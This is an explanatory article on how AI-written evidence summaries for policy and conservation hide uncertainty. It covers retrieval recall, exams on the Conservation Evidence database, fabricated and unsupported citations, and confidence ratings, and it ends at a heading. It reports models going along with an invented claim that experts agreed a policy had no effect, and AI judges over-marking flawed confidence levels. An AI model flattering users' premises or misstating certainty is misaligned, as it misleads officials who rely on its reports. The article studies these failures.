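# AI-written evidence summaries in policy and conservation: how they hide uncertainty and blur responsibility

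## What an evidence summary is for and how AI writes one

An evidence synthesis is a document that gathers and weighs the studies on a question. Governments, health services and conservation bodies use syntheses for decision support, meaning information that helps a named person or body decide what to do, such as whether to fund a vaccine or build a wildlife crossing. Until recently, people wrote all of them. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, large language models (LLMs) have taken over a growing part of the work. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text and then tuned to follow instructions. It can produce several pages of fluent prose in minutes from a stack of papers or only a question. An AI synthesis is a summary of several sources written wholly or mainly by an LLM.

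Officials started using AI tools early. Copyright Clearance Center's *Government Policy, Science Research, and Machine Authors* (2024) reports that an AI working group in the US House of Representatives obtained 40 ChatGPT licences within months of the chatbot's launch. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Policymakers’ Adoption of AI* (2026) describes policymakers increasingly turning to commercial models because the models condense large amounts of material quickly.

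### What a decision-maker needs to know

A minister or reserve manager who reads a synthesis will rarely read the studies behind it, so the synthesis has to include what the studies found, how certain the findings are, where they apply, and what nobody has studied yet. Conservation Evidence's *We have enough evidence to tackle the most prevalent threats* (2026) cautions that actions which reduced the harm from farming in Europe may not transfer to Africa, where the species, environment and economic conditions differ. A manager in Kenya who reads only that an action "works" might wrongly assume that it will work there. Managers also need to know about evidence gaps, meaning questions, places, species or actions with few or no studies, so that they can treat an untested action as an experiment and monitor it.

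In medicine, Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, condenses all of this into a "Summary of findings" table at the front of each review. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example on compression stockings for flights of more than six hours. Among low-risk travellers, stockings cut symptomless deep-vein clots from about 10 per 1,000 people to 1 per 1,000, and the table rates the certainty of that result as high. Stockings also reduced swelling by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, but the certainty of that result is low. According to a footnote, all nine studies used only below-knee stockings. The table has no estimate for clots with symptoms, which a traveller would probably care about more, because none of the 2,821 participants developed one.

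### How a systematic review keeps its choices visible

A table like that comes from a systematic review, a synthesis whose authors follow a published method. They settle the question and write a protocol, a plan that fixes how they will search and which studies they will accept before they know the results. This makes it harder to bend the rules towards a favoured answer. They then record which databases they searched and with which terms, so that someone else can repeat the search. Two or three people typically screen tens of thousands of titles and abstracts, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, and read the promising papers in full before deciding which to include. They then appraise each study's quality, extract its data in a set way, combine the results and report it all.

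Each stage leaves a record. The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (2023), which sets standards for reviews in environmental management, publishes a tool for judging how reliable a review is. The tool starts with the review's question, because nobody can assess the later decisions about searching and screening unless that question is well defined. A reader who doubts a conclusion can check the record and find, say, that the reviewers excluded every study in Spanish. Outsiders can then challenge such choices, which may be wrong even when they are recorded.

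The certainty ratings in the stockings table come from GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a scheme that over 100 organisations have adopted, the World Health Organization among them. GRADE rates the evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high, and evidence from other kinds of study generally starts at low. Reviewers then usually take off one level for each serious problem and two for a very serious one. The problems that count are:

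- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
- inconsistency, where results disagree and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, where the studies cover somewhat different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question
- imprecision, from too few participants or events
- publication bias, where unwelcome results have probably stayed in a drawer.

The swelling result was rated down because nobody had validated the scale and the measurement was not blinded to who had worn stockings. A very large effect can move a rating back up. At moderate certainty, the true effect is likely to be close to the estimate, while at low certainty it may be substantially different (Cochrane, 2021). Cochrane requires its reviewers to justify every rating in writing.

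Climate science needed a looser system because researchers cannot run randomised trials on the atmosphere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for describing uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors use both ratings to assign a confidence level on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Confidence is a judgement and has no number attached. Where authors can put a probability on an outcome, they use likelihood terms: "virtually certain" (99–100%), "very likely" (90–100%), "likely" (66–100%), "about as likely as not" (33–66%), "unlikely" (0–33%), "very unlikely" (0–10%) and "exceptionally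 unlikely" (0–1%). They may not use "about as likely as not" to admit ignorance and must describe the state of the evidence instead. They must also include a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how they got from the evidence to the rating.

In both schemes, ordinary words have exact meanings. An editor who changes "likely" to "expected" in an IPCC sentence, perhaps only to avoid repetition, removes a probability range.

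### Conservation Evidence, and why speed matters

The best-known attempt to do this work for wildlife is Conservation Evidence, a free online database run from the University of Cambridge. It collects studies that tested a conservation action, such as a way of managing a meadow, and summarises each in plain language. Panels of experts then categorise how effective each action is. By spring 2026, the database covered 4,120 actions and 9,550 studies (Conservation Evidence, 2026). The compilers go through every paper in chosen journals and report series instead of relying on keyword searches, as *Exploring gaps, biases, and research priorities in the evidence for reptile conservation* (2025) describes for the reptile section, which holds 707 studies.

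Many of the studies are weak by medical standards. Conservation Evidence's *Are we getting better at knowing what actually works in conservation* (2026) found that 74% of studies in the database in 1970 measured an outcome only after the action, with no comparison. By 2023 that share had fallen to 33%, and randomised trials had risen from almost none to around 15%. Most of this literature would still start at low certainty under GRADE's usual rule, so omitting the ratings from a conservation summary is probably more misleading than omitting them from a medical one.

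The method is also expensive, and too slow for urgent work such as protecting a declining species or informing a parliamentary inquiry. Conservation Evidence's *We are losing global biodiversity at an alarming rate* says the team and more than 600 experts have scanned over 1.2 million papers in more than 670 journals. It says reviewing all the actions for one small subject costs £80,000 and takes about a year, and a full synopsis on grassland takes five person-years. A medical systematic review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to the New Republic article, and early in the Covid-19 pandemic even accelerated reviews were often out of date when they appeared.

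The literature keeps growing. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the IPCC's first assessment cited a number of studies equal to 60% of the indexed research on climate change, and its sixth only around 15%. Some of that fall may reflect more selective authors, but the volume of research raises the risk that they overlook something important. Responses include AI and the rapid evidence assessment, a shorter review that may give up some completeness for speed. *A Standardized Definition of Rapid Evidence Assessment for Environmental Applications* (Webb, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) tries to define the term.

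### The early case for AI

In an influential early article, *AI tools as science policy advisers* (*Nature*, 2023), Allegra, Tyler and colleagues argued that LLMs could be excellent at synthesising evidence for policymakers, "but only with appropriate safeguards and humans in the loop". CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where two of the authors worked, identifies the tasks in question as evidence synthesis and drafting policy briefs. Chris Tyler, a former science adviser in the House of Commons, told the Copyright Clearance Center that such tools would take over much of the "donkey work" of scoping an inquiry, so that advisers could spend their time talking face to face with the people they advise and checking that a synthesis answers the question those people asked.

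Berger-Tal, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging AI to improve evidence synthesis in conservation*, saw uses for AI at every stage of a review, from framing the question to reporting the answer. They hoped it would widen coverage as well as save time, because most remaining biodiversity is in the Global South and reviewers often miss local studies that are not in English, which a model can translate. It could also help to find reports outside journals and keep a review up to date after publication. They tested the claim about speed on 11,270 search records about artificial light and bird movement, which people had already screened by hand. Rayyan, a program that learns from a reviewer's decisions and ranks likely papers first, found 169 of the 174 relevant papers after the reviewer had looked at fewer than a fifth of the records.

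That is a strong result, but it covers only one topic and only the sorting of studies. Rayyan changes the order in which a person reads the studies, but the person still decides which to include, so there is still a record of those choices. The test provides no evidence on whether a model can write the summary. Berger-Tal and colleagues rated AI as less reliable at appraising studies and extracting data than at screening, and warned that models could miss relevant papers, add material that was not in the source and draw overconfident conclusions. They wanted people to check the output at each stage.

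The publisher Elsevier had a prototype that wrote policy narratives. Rachel Martin, who worked on it, told the Copyright Clearance Center that test readers all said the narratives read well, and none objected that a machine had written them. But they asked for a clear number that they could trace to a study and cite.

### How a model writes a summary

Chatbots, retrieval systems and research agents can produce reports that look much alike, and they lose the reviewer's trail in different places.

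A plain chatbot with its web search switched off has no papers to consult when someone asks it whether hedgerows help bees. During training, software adjusted billions of numerical weights until the model predicted its training text well, and that text mixed journal articles with news stories, blogs and much else. To answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), picks one, appends it and repeats. It never searches for studies or rejects any, so there are no inclusion decisions to record. It generates references the same way, so it can produce a fabricated citation, one to a source that does not exist.

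In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents before the model writes. It first splits the documents into passages and usually converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for passages with similar meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, ranks the passages by their closeness to it and gives the top few to the model, which writes its answer from them. In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025) compared ten models and six retrieval set-ups on the Conservation Evidence database and identified the model and the retrieval method as the most critical parts of such a system. Readers can open the passages that a RAG answer cites, which is a real advantage over a plain chatbot, but they can't see why other passages were left out.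 If the system passes on ten passages, it drops the eleventh because of a similarity score, regardless of the study's merits, whereas a systematic reviewer who excludes a paper after reading it should be able to give a reason.

A deep research agent repeats the cycle. It breaks the question into parts, runs searches, uses what it reads to choose further searches, and after some minutes writes a long report with citations. Such a system can log its queries and the pages it opened, so part of the search record may survive. But it plans as it goes instead of following a protocol fixed in advance, and the log may not show why it passed over one study, relied on another or stopped when it did. A user can ask for reasons afterwards, but the answer is also generated text and may not match what drove the choice. Repeating the exercise may not help either. The New Republic article reports that AI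 review tools can return different studies and different results when given the same question at different times.

Al Khourdajie judged in September 2025 that tools of this kind could not yet appraise a study's quality or weigh conflicting findings. Models have improved fast since then, but even when a model appraises studies well, readers can't check its judgements unless its designers make it record one for each study.

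### The concern

Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, warn of "persuasive but misleading syntheses that obscure uncertainty and diffuse accountability". The paper, published in the *Journal of Applied Ecology*, covers camera traps, sound recorders and satellites as well as language models, and much of it sets out a roadmap for responsible use. The warning comes at the end of a sentence listing key challenges and is the only challenge in that sentence without a citation. The paper uses no data and does not test the claim, so the warning is best read as a hypothesis from 21 specialists, several of whom work at conservation bodies that would have to deal with the consequences.

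Accountability means a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The review trail makes this practical for a synthesis. If a systematic review wrongly leaves out a study, an official can find the decision and ask the people who made it. This is harder with a RAG system, because the official who pasted its summary into a briefing never saw the missing study, and the engineer who set the retrieval cut-off didn't know what question the summary would answer.

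"Obscure uncertainty" covers several faults, which the stockings table helps to separate. A model summarising that review might write that stockings prevented fatal clots in the lungs. This is false content, because nobody in the studies had a clot in the lungs or died, and anyone who opens the source can catch it. Another summary might be accurate in every sentence but never mention that the studies could not estimate the effect on clots with symptoms. Readers cannot detect this missing content by rereading the summary; they have to know the evidence already or look for it. When the summary omits a whole study, even checking every citation will not help. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at Texas A&M University's medical library, told The New Republic that AI "gives you false sense that everything has been searched".

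A summary might also say, in the same tone, that stockings prevent symptomless clots and that they reduce swelling. Both claims match real results and both citations would pass a check, but the summary presents the findings as equally certain when one has a high rating and the other a low one. Readers need the ratings that the summary left out to spot this misplaced confidence.

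## How relevant evidence gets left out

When a model writes from retrieved documents, it leaves out any study that the search missed. Suppose a highways department asks whether "toad tunnels" cut deaths on a road, and the best study on the question (an invented one) calls them "amphibian underpasses". That study can be lost in the keyword or embedding search, in the reranking step that often follows, or at the final cut-off. In each case, the department still receives a fluent paragraph about the remaining studies.

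### From the question to the documents the model sees

Keyword search, or sparse retrieval, looks for documents that contain the words of the question. A common formula, BM25, scores each document by how often the query's terms appear in it, adjusted for the document's length. A study that uses other words scores badly. Systematic reviewers therefore search with long strings of synonyms, but even these searches miss studies. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of machine-learning research, ran such a search over two databases and revised it whenever it failed to find papers already known to be relevant. The final version still missed about one in seven of those papers, mostly ones that didn't use the field's usual vocabulary.

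Results vary far more when a language model writes the search. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested this on 81 published medical reviews and measured recall, the share of relevant studies that a search retrieves. Average recall was 0.62, but 35 searches found every relevant study and 18 found none. With a better prompt for picking out the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, average recall rose to 0.87 and only three searches found none. But an official who asks a chatbot a question can't see which prompt it uses to write the search.

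Embedding search, or dense retrieval, compares meanings, so it would probably connect "toad tunnel" with "amphibian underpass", but it sometimes returns evidence on a related action instead of the right one. Iyer and colleagues measured this on the Conservation Evidence database with 1,867 questions, each written from the page on one conservation action, so the correct page was known. Keyword search retrieved that page for 61.8% of questions and embedding search for 75.2%. For roughly another 10% of questions, embedding search returned a page on the right topic but the wrong action, as if the department had asked about tunnels and received the evidence on roadside fences. Keyword search rarely did this. When it missed the page, it usually missed the whole topic, which a reader is more likely to notice.

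A reranker is a slower model that compares the question with the text of each candidate document and moves the best matches to the top. In the hybrid strategy that Iyer and colleagues tested, the reranker took the top five pages from each search and kept two. This raised the hit rate to 83.2%, the best of the three strategies. But a reranker can only reorder the candidates it receives, so it could not recover the toad study if it came sixth in both lists.

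Every system also needs a cut-off, because long inputs cost more to process. Elicit, a commercial research assistant, keeps the 500 studies it ranks as most relevant. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested Elicit's paid version on the questions of four completed health reviews. Its recall averaged 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Elicit missed 125 of the 195 studies the reviewers had included. Of these, 91 were not in its top 500, although 76 of them were in the index it searches.

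Elicit's automatic screening rejected the other 34. One of them met every criterion and scored 4.8, but the threshold for inclusion was "greater than 4.8". Yet Elicit accepted several other studies with the same score. In another review, Elicit treated two copies of one paper as separate studies, scored them 4.1 and 4.8, and accepted only the second.

Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed. About 42% of the studies it selected were relevant, compared with under 8% of the records from the human searches. This makes Elicit useful for a first look at a topic, but it also makes the losses hard to notice, because someone reading the list sees many relevant papers and has little reason to suspect that most of the other relevant ones are missing. Elicit shows users its reasons for rejecting a study within the top 500, but not for leaving out a study ranked 501st.

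Elicit's recall was lowest for the policy questions, at 25.5% for a review of physical activity schemes that UK councils could fund and 27.6% for one on the harms of vaping. It was 69.2% for a review of drugs used in fertility treatment. Lau and Golder suggest that drug questions are easier because their criteria are clearer, but four reviews are too few to confirm this. Low recall is common among such tools. Adam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, summarises 18 studies of 22 AI search tools for a US health research agency and gives a median recall of 17%, with a range from 0% to 97%.

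According to McGill University, Consensus, an AI research assistant that charts how far studies agree, answered "Can ivermectin treat cancer?" with a graph that leaned heavily towards yes, although the text beside it said that evidence in humans was insufficient. The graph was based on a limited number of papers, and users could not tell why the tool had picked them.

Deep research agents search repeatedly, which gives them more chances to find relevant papers. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that a system that also follows up reference lists had about ten times the recall of a plain keyword search. Agents can still miss many relevant papers. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found only 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited in their surveys, and the best of three newer agents tested later found 25.1%. These figures probably understate the agents' performance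 because people also cite papers for reasons other than their topic, such as crediting software, as *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* points out. Even long searches can fail. *ScholarQuest* (2026) reports 20 queries out of 1,111 on which three agents each went through hundreds of papers, on average, without finding a single right one.

### An exam on conservation evidence

The questions from Iyer and colleagues also show how much a missing document matters to the answer. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote multiple-choice questions with four options from the database's summaries of evidence. Automatic filters left the 1,867 questions, and two members of the Conservation Evidence team picked out 45 clear ones by hand. Six of their colleagues, all experts who curate the database, answered those 45 with the website open. Ten models took both sets under six conditions. GPT-4o scored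 highest and Llama 3.1 8B lowest in every condition on the large set:

| Condition | What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | No documents | 62.6% | 69.8% |
| Oracle | The right page | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Confused | The right page and a random one on the same topic | 86.1% | 94.4% |
| Sparse | Two pages from keyword search | 73.9% | 83.2% |
| Dense | Two pages from embedding search | 77.8% | 86.1% |
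| Hybrid | Two pages chosen by the reranker | 80.1% | 90.2% |

Without documents, the models got about a third of the questions wrong. Guessing would score 25%, so they had clearly learned some conservation science in training, probably in part from the database itself, which is free online. With hybrid retrieval on the 45 hand-picked questions, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored 97.8%, while the experts averaged 94.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse than the experts. Hybrid retrieval found the right page about as often as the experts did (88.9% against 87.8%). The experts took a median of about 140 seconds per question.

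This is good evidence that a carefully built system can help people search a curated database, the use that Iyer and colleagues consider justified. They expect general chatbots used "out-of-the-box" to perform poorly as advisers.

The table also gives some evidence of what happens when retrieval fails. On the large set, the hybrid strategy missed the right page for about one question in six. If GPT-4o scored 94.4% whenever it had that page, as it did in the "confused" condition, its overall result implies that it answered around 70% of the remaining questions correctly, almost exactly its score with no documents. It may have relied on its training or on a related page with a similar message. Either way, a user would see an answer with two retrieved pages, and nothing in the answer would show that the search had failed.

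Multiple-choice questions can't show how a model would write a summary. Each question determines in advance which finding matters, but a model writing freely has to choose. It might describe two studies in which an action helped and omit a third in which it did harm, and this exam would not reveal the omission. Each question also concerned a single action, so no model had to reconcile evidence from several pages. The researchers removed questions that asked only how effective an action was. They regard the scores as a plausible upper bound and expect free-text answers to be worse.

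All ten models date from 2024 and easily beat the older GPT-3.5, so current models would presumably do even better when given the right page. But a better writing model would not by itself fix retrieval, because separate, much smaller models did the embedding and reranking.

### Actions that nobody has tested

At the time of the exam, the database listed 3,890 conservation actions. Studies had tested 2,250 of them, leaving 1,640 (42%) untested. Iyer and colleagues used only the tested actions, which made sense because the exam needed right answers. But this meant "nobody has tested this" was never the right answer, so the scores don't measure how the models would handle untested actions.

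If one of the 1,640 actions were planting thorny scrub around ponds to keep dogs away from newts, a curated entry would read "no evidence found". A warden who read that could still plant the scrub, but would know that it was an experiment and might leave some ponds unplanted for comparison and count the newts each spring.

Suppose the warden asks a system built like the one in the exam. It always passes two pages to the model, so it would send the closest matches, perhaps one on fencing ponds and another on planting scrub for birds. The model might then write that scrub around ponds "can reduce disturbance and provide valuable habitat, particularly where visitor pressure is high", and cite both pages. The studies are real and the advice sounds sensible, but the warden wouldn't learn that nobody has tried the action and measured the result, and would have little reason to monitor it. A good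 model might respond that neither page covers the question, but the exam can't show how often that would happen.

Even when an AI tool accurately reports that it found no studies, its report is weaker evidence of a gap than the same statement in a curated entry. Conservation Evidence's compilers read through whole journals, so their statement covers a known body of literature. A tool with the 39.5% recall that Lau and Golder measured could easily miss the only two studies on a subject and report a gap that doesn't exist.

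### Reading only the abstract

A tool may also have only a study's abstract, because paywalls and copyright restrict access to many full papers. In the comparison above, Elicit ranked studies by title and abstract. It rejected some studies that the human reviewers had included, and its reasons included uncertainty about the participants' ages and about whether the research took place in the UK. A human reviewer who is unsure about such a detail would normally open the paper.

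Abstracts may also make findings seem stronger than the full paper does. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The model scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in each article's abstract, discussion and conclusion. In six of the journals, including those on healthcare, agronomy and sustainability, the discussion made the weakest claims. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

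Authors usually explain possible problems with their results in the discussion section, so a tool that isn't given this section could miss the caveats. The study didn't test this. The model had the full article when it rated each section, and it wasn't asked to write a summary from the abstract alone. All the journals also belong to one publisher, MDPI.

### Regions, languages and species

AI-written summaries are more likely to leave out some kinds of evidence than others. In *Emerging Applications of Large Language Models in Ecology and Conservation Science*, Mammides, Gu and colleagues note that English dominates scientific publishing, while important ecological findings often appear in local journals. They also warn that biases in training data can leave minority voices underrepresented. A study of a local fishery published in Indonesian, for example, could be missed for several reasons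 at once. The search index may not include the journal, an English query won't match the study's keywords, and the model probably saw little similar text in training.

The machine translation that Berger-Tal and colleagues hoped for would help only once a search has found the study. This can happen even when a study has no English version, as it did with three papers that Elicit picked out in the vaping review.

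On the exam, the models did best on questions about natural pest control and wildlife on artificial marine structures. They did worst on reptiles, invasive freshwater species, and butterflies and moths, while retrieval was weakest for Mediterranean farmland. Iyer and colleagues saw no obvious pattern by species group or region, so the results don't suggest that models simply fail on whatever scientists study least. But all the questions came from evidence already in the database, which has geographic, taxonomic and language biases. The exam therefore can't reveal gaps that exist because nobody has studied a species or because the compilers never found the study.

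### Fake and retracted papers

Retrieval can also fill the limited space with papers that should not be there. *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, a 2025 comment in *Nature* by Reynolds and colleagues at Cambridge's Department of Zoology, warns of "poisoned literature" and says that AI-generated fake papers threaten the reliability of evidence synthesis. It points to a manuscript by the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which passed peer review for a machine-learning workshop in March 2025. The system had really run the experiments it reported, so the paper was not a fraud, but it showed that a machine-written paper could get past reviewers.

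Search tools have no built-in way to detect a convincing fake paper. A fake written to look like ordinary research on a topic will contain the right keywords and have an embedding close to those of genuine studies. If the system passes on only a few documents, the fake may also take the place of a genuine study.

It is uncertain how many papers are fake. Publishers estimate that about 2% of the papers submitted to most journals probably are, according to *Fake papers abound in the literature* (2025), but that figure includes papers they reject and fakes made without AI. There is firmer data on invented references in published papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a Columbia University audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited at least one study that does not exist, and in the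 first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 did. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because people and AI tools both use reviews as shortcuts. One invented reference doesn't prove that a paper's own data are false. The auditors think that AI writing tools and companies selling fraudulent papers may both have contributed to the rise.

Retracted papers, which journals have formally withdrawn, cause a similar problem. Human reviewers cite them too, and Madhavapeddy (2025), in *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?*, says most reviews that cite them remain uncorrected a year after their authors are notified. AI tools may be no better at catching them. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 retracted or otherwise flagged papers 30 times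 each, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned these retractions or concerns. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, likewise concluded that no free AI tool could reliably detect or exclude retracted studies.

### Citations that lead nowhere, or to the wrong paper

Fabricated citations have caused several public scandals. In an unsupported citation, the source is real but doesn't support the summary's claim, so the error is harder to notice.

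*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems gave as sources. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open. Between 3% and 13% of all addresses did not open and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. These made up 10.7% of the addresses from the two deep research agents together and 4.8% of those from the eight models that ran a simple search.

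Google's agent gave about 113 web addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's gave about 41 and invented 3.5%. A long list of sources therefore doesn't show that each one is sound. In a separate test on expert questions, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses in mathematics failed to open, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Newer systems have since been released. An automatic link checker reduced failures to below 1% for the three models that used it.

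Citations to the wrong paper are harder to fix than citations to papers that don't exist. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave AI agents unsolved biomedical questions and access to research databases, then checked 4,863 of their citations. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper, perhaps because the agents could copy identifiers from the databases. But 15.9% of the citations that did lead to a real paper did not support the claim attached to them. One agent reported that a Covid-19 vaccine was about 91% effective, which was roughly right, but cited an eye-disease study that never mentions vaccines. A language model judged whether each paper supported the claim, and a second model from a different developer put the unsupported rate at 10.6%. Even at that lower rate, unsupported citations, which a link checker would not catch, were about 15 times as common as fabricated ones.

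Many of these errors arise when a system combines sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three leading open-source deep research systems, in which separate components search, take notes and write the report. Errors included claims that a component's input did not support and missing or incomplete citations. Components that summarised one document at a time made errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised all of a search's results together made errors in 62.0% of sentences. The component that assembles AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in that report. Most of the errors it introduced were citation faults, but about 31% were claims that its input did not support.

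The method relies on an automatic judge that matched human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the percentages are approximate. The gap between 0.9% and 62.0% also partly reflects differences between the underlying models. The result is still a concern for evidence synthesis, which depends on combining studies.

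## Whether AI models can judge how strong the evidence is

Even when a search finds the right studies, the model still has to judge how much they prove. Suppose the toad study reported that deaths on the road fell from 200 a year to 50 after the tunnels opened. A model that repeats those numbers has retrieved a fact. To weigh the evidence, a reviewer would also ask whether toads declined everywhere in those years, whether other studies agree and whether the result would hold on other roads, and would then decide how certain the result is. Researchers have tested AI models on tasks that resemble weighing evidence, but in some of these tests the models were given no evidence, so the scores mostly reflect what the models learned in training.

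### Red List categories from a name alone

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List sorts species by extinction risk, from "least concern" through "vulnerable", "endangered" and "critically endangered" to "extinct". A separate category, "data deficient", covers species that scientists know too little about. Assessors apply numerical thresholds. Under one criterion, a species counts as endangered if its population has fallen by at least 50% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and as critically endangered if it has fallen by at least 80%. Population counts are often patchy, so assessors have to judge how far to trust them.

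*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, August 2025) tested five models on 21,955 species that IUCN had reassessed in 2022 and 2023. On multiple-choice questions about a species' taxonomy, from kingdom down to family, the models averaged 94.9%. When asked for a species' Red List category, they averaged 27.2%. A program that gave every species the most common category would have scored 32.2% (the paper mistakenly describes the models' average as higher than this). The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 42.8%.

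Uryu concludes that models are good at retrieving information but poor at conservation reasoning, and suggests that their architecture is part of the reason. The test can't support that conclusion, because the prompt for the status task gave a species name, the list of categories and a few sample answers, but no population counts, trends or range maps, and web search was off. A human assessor given only the name of an obscure plant could not apply the thresholds either. A model could answer correctly only by recalling the category from training or guessing it from what it had learned about the species or its relatives.

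The errors also look like failures of recall. The models correctly classified 50.8% of mammals but only 19.3% of plants, probably because people write far more about mammals. Some wrong answers may have been older categories that IUCN has since changed. Most errors were small, averaging about one category off, but classifying an endangered species as vulnerable could still affect its funding.

The result is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's memory for a species' status. Anyone can look up the status on the Red List, and so could a model with web search. But the test doesn't show whether a model given the population data could apply the criteria correctly.

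### Confidence levels for climate conclusions

A test on climate science comes closer to weighing, because the models received evidence. Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, collected 612 conclusions from the latest full IPCC assessment, each with the confidence level that its expert authors had assigned. Lu hid the level, gave the models the passage of evidence that led up to the conclusion and asked them to choose low, medium or high. In a control condition, the models saw the conclusion and the name of its section but no evidence. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The scores date from the first half of 2025:

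| Model | Correct with evidence | Correct without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |
| Always answering "high" | 55% | 55% |

All three models did better when given the evidence, so they were not working from memory alone. But the best of them matched the IPCC's rating only about two-thirds of the time, 11 percentage points more often than a program that always answered "high". This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because more than half of the conclusions were rated "high". On the macro-averaged F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts the three levels equally, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.65 and the always-"high" program scored 0.24, so DeepSeek-R1 could tell the levels apart to some extent. A perfect score is an unrealistic target, since a different panel of experts might have chosen differently in some cases.

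The task was easier than a real review in one important way, because the AI models didn't have to appraise any of the original papers. They only had to assign a label based on summaries written by IPCC authors, and those summaries often mention disagreement or weak models.

In a second task, the same models wrote the conclusions themselves, including confidence levels, and GPT-4o marked the results. It gave all three models close to full marks for how appropriate their confidence was. Those marks are hard to reconcile with the first task, in which every model chose the wrong level at least a third of the time. Lu warns that AI judges may share the faults of the models they mark or favour text that resembles their own. An AI judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that a summary's confidence levels are right.

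### Policy findings that run against intuition

Where evidence is thin, a model may fall back on what sounds plausible. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), Yanjie He tested for this using 40 published findings from economics and social science, sorted by whether an informed layperson would have expected them. One surprising finding was that fining parents for late daycare pickups made more of them late. Four models answered questions about each finding ten times under each of five kinds of prompt, producing 8,000 answers in May 2026. GPT-5.2 was right 96.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%.

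Overall, surprising findings were no harder for the models than obvious ones. In 26 of the cases, the models had to say whether a policy had increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference. They were right 69% of the time when the result was surprising and 68.2% when it was obvious. Telling the models to think step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious results but by only 13.8 on surprising ones. The paper suggests that the reasoning starts from the common expectation and only partly overcomes it. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on 13 obvious and eight surprising cases, and the three people who checked the obvious and surprising labels reached only fair agreement.

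The effect was much larger when the prompt included an invented claim that analysts agreed the policy had done nothing. Accuracy on the same 26 cases fell from 72% with a plain question to 34.2%, about the same as random guessing. An official who asks a chatbot to confirm that "experts agree the scheme had no effect" may therefore get a yes whatever the research found.

Asking the models again would not have exposed many of the errors. When He took the majority answer from each set of ten repeats, overall accuracy rose only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to give the same wrong answer each time.

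Like the Red List test, this one supplied no studies to read. He chose findings prominent enough that the models had probably seen them in training, so GPT-5.2's high score could reflect better recall, better reasoning or both. Some of the official answers are also disputable. The models did worst, at 38%, on whether laws that let people carry concealed handguns increase violent crime. The benchmark counts "increase" as correct, but researchers still debate the question. A careful adviser would mention that debate, but the answer format did not allow it.

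### Noticing that a paper has no answer

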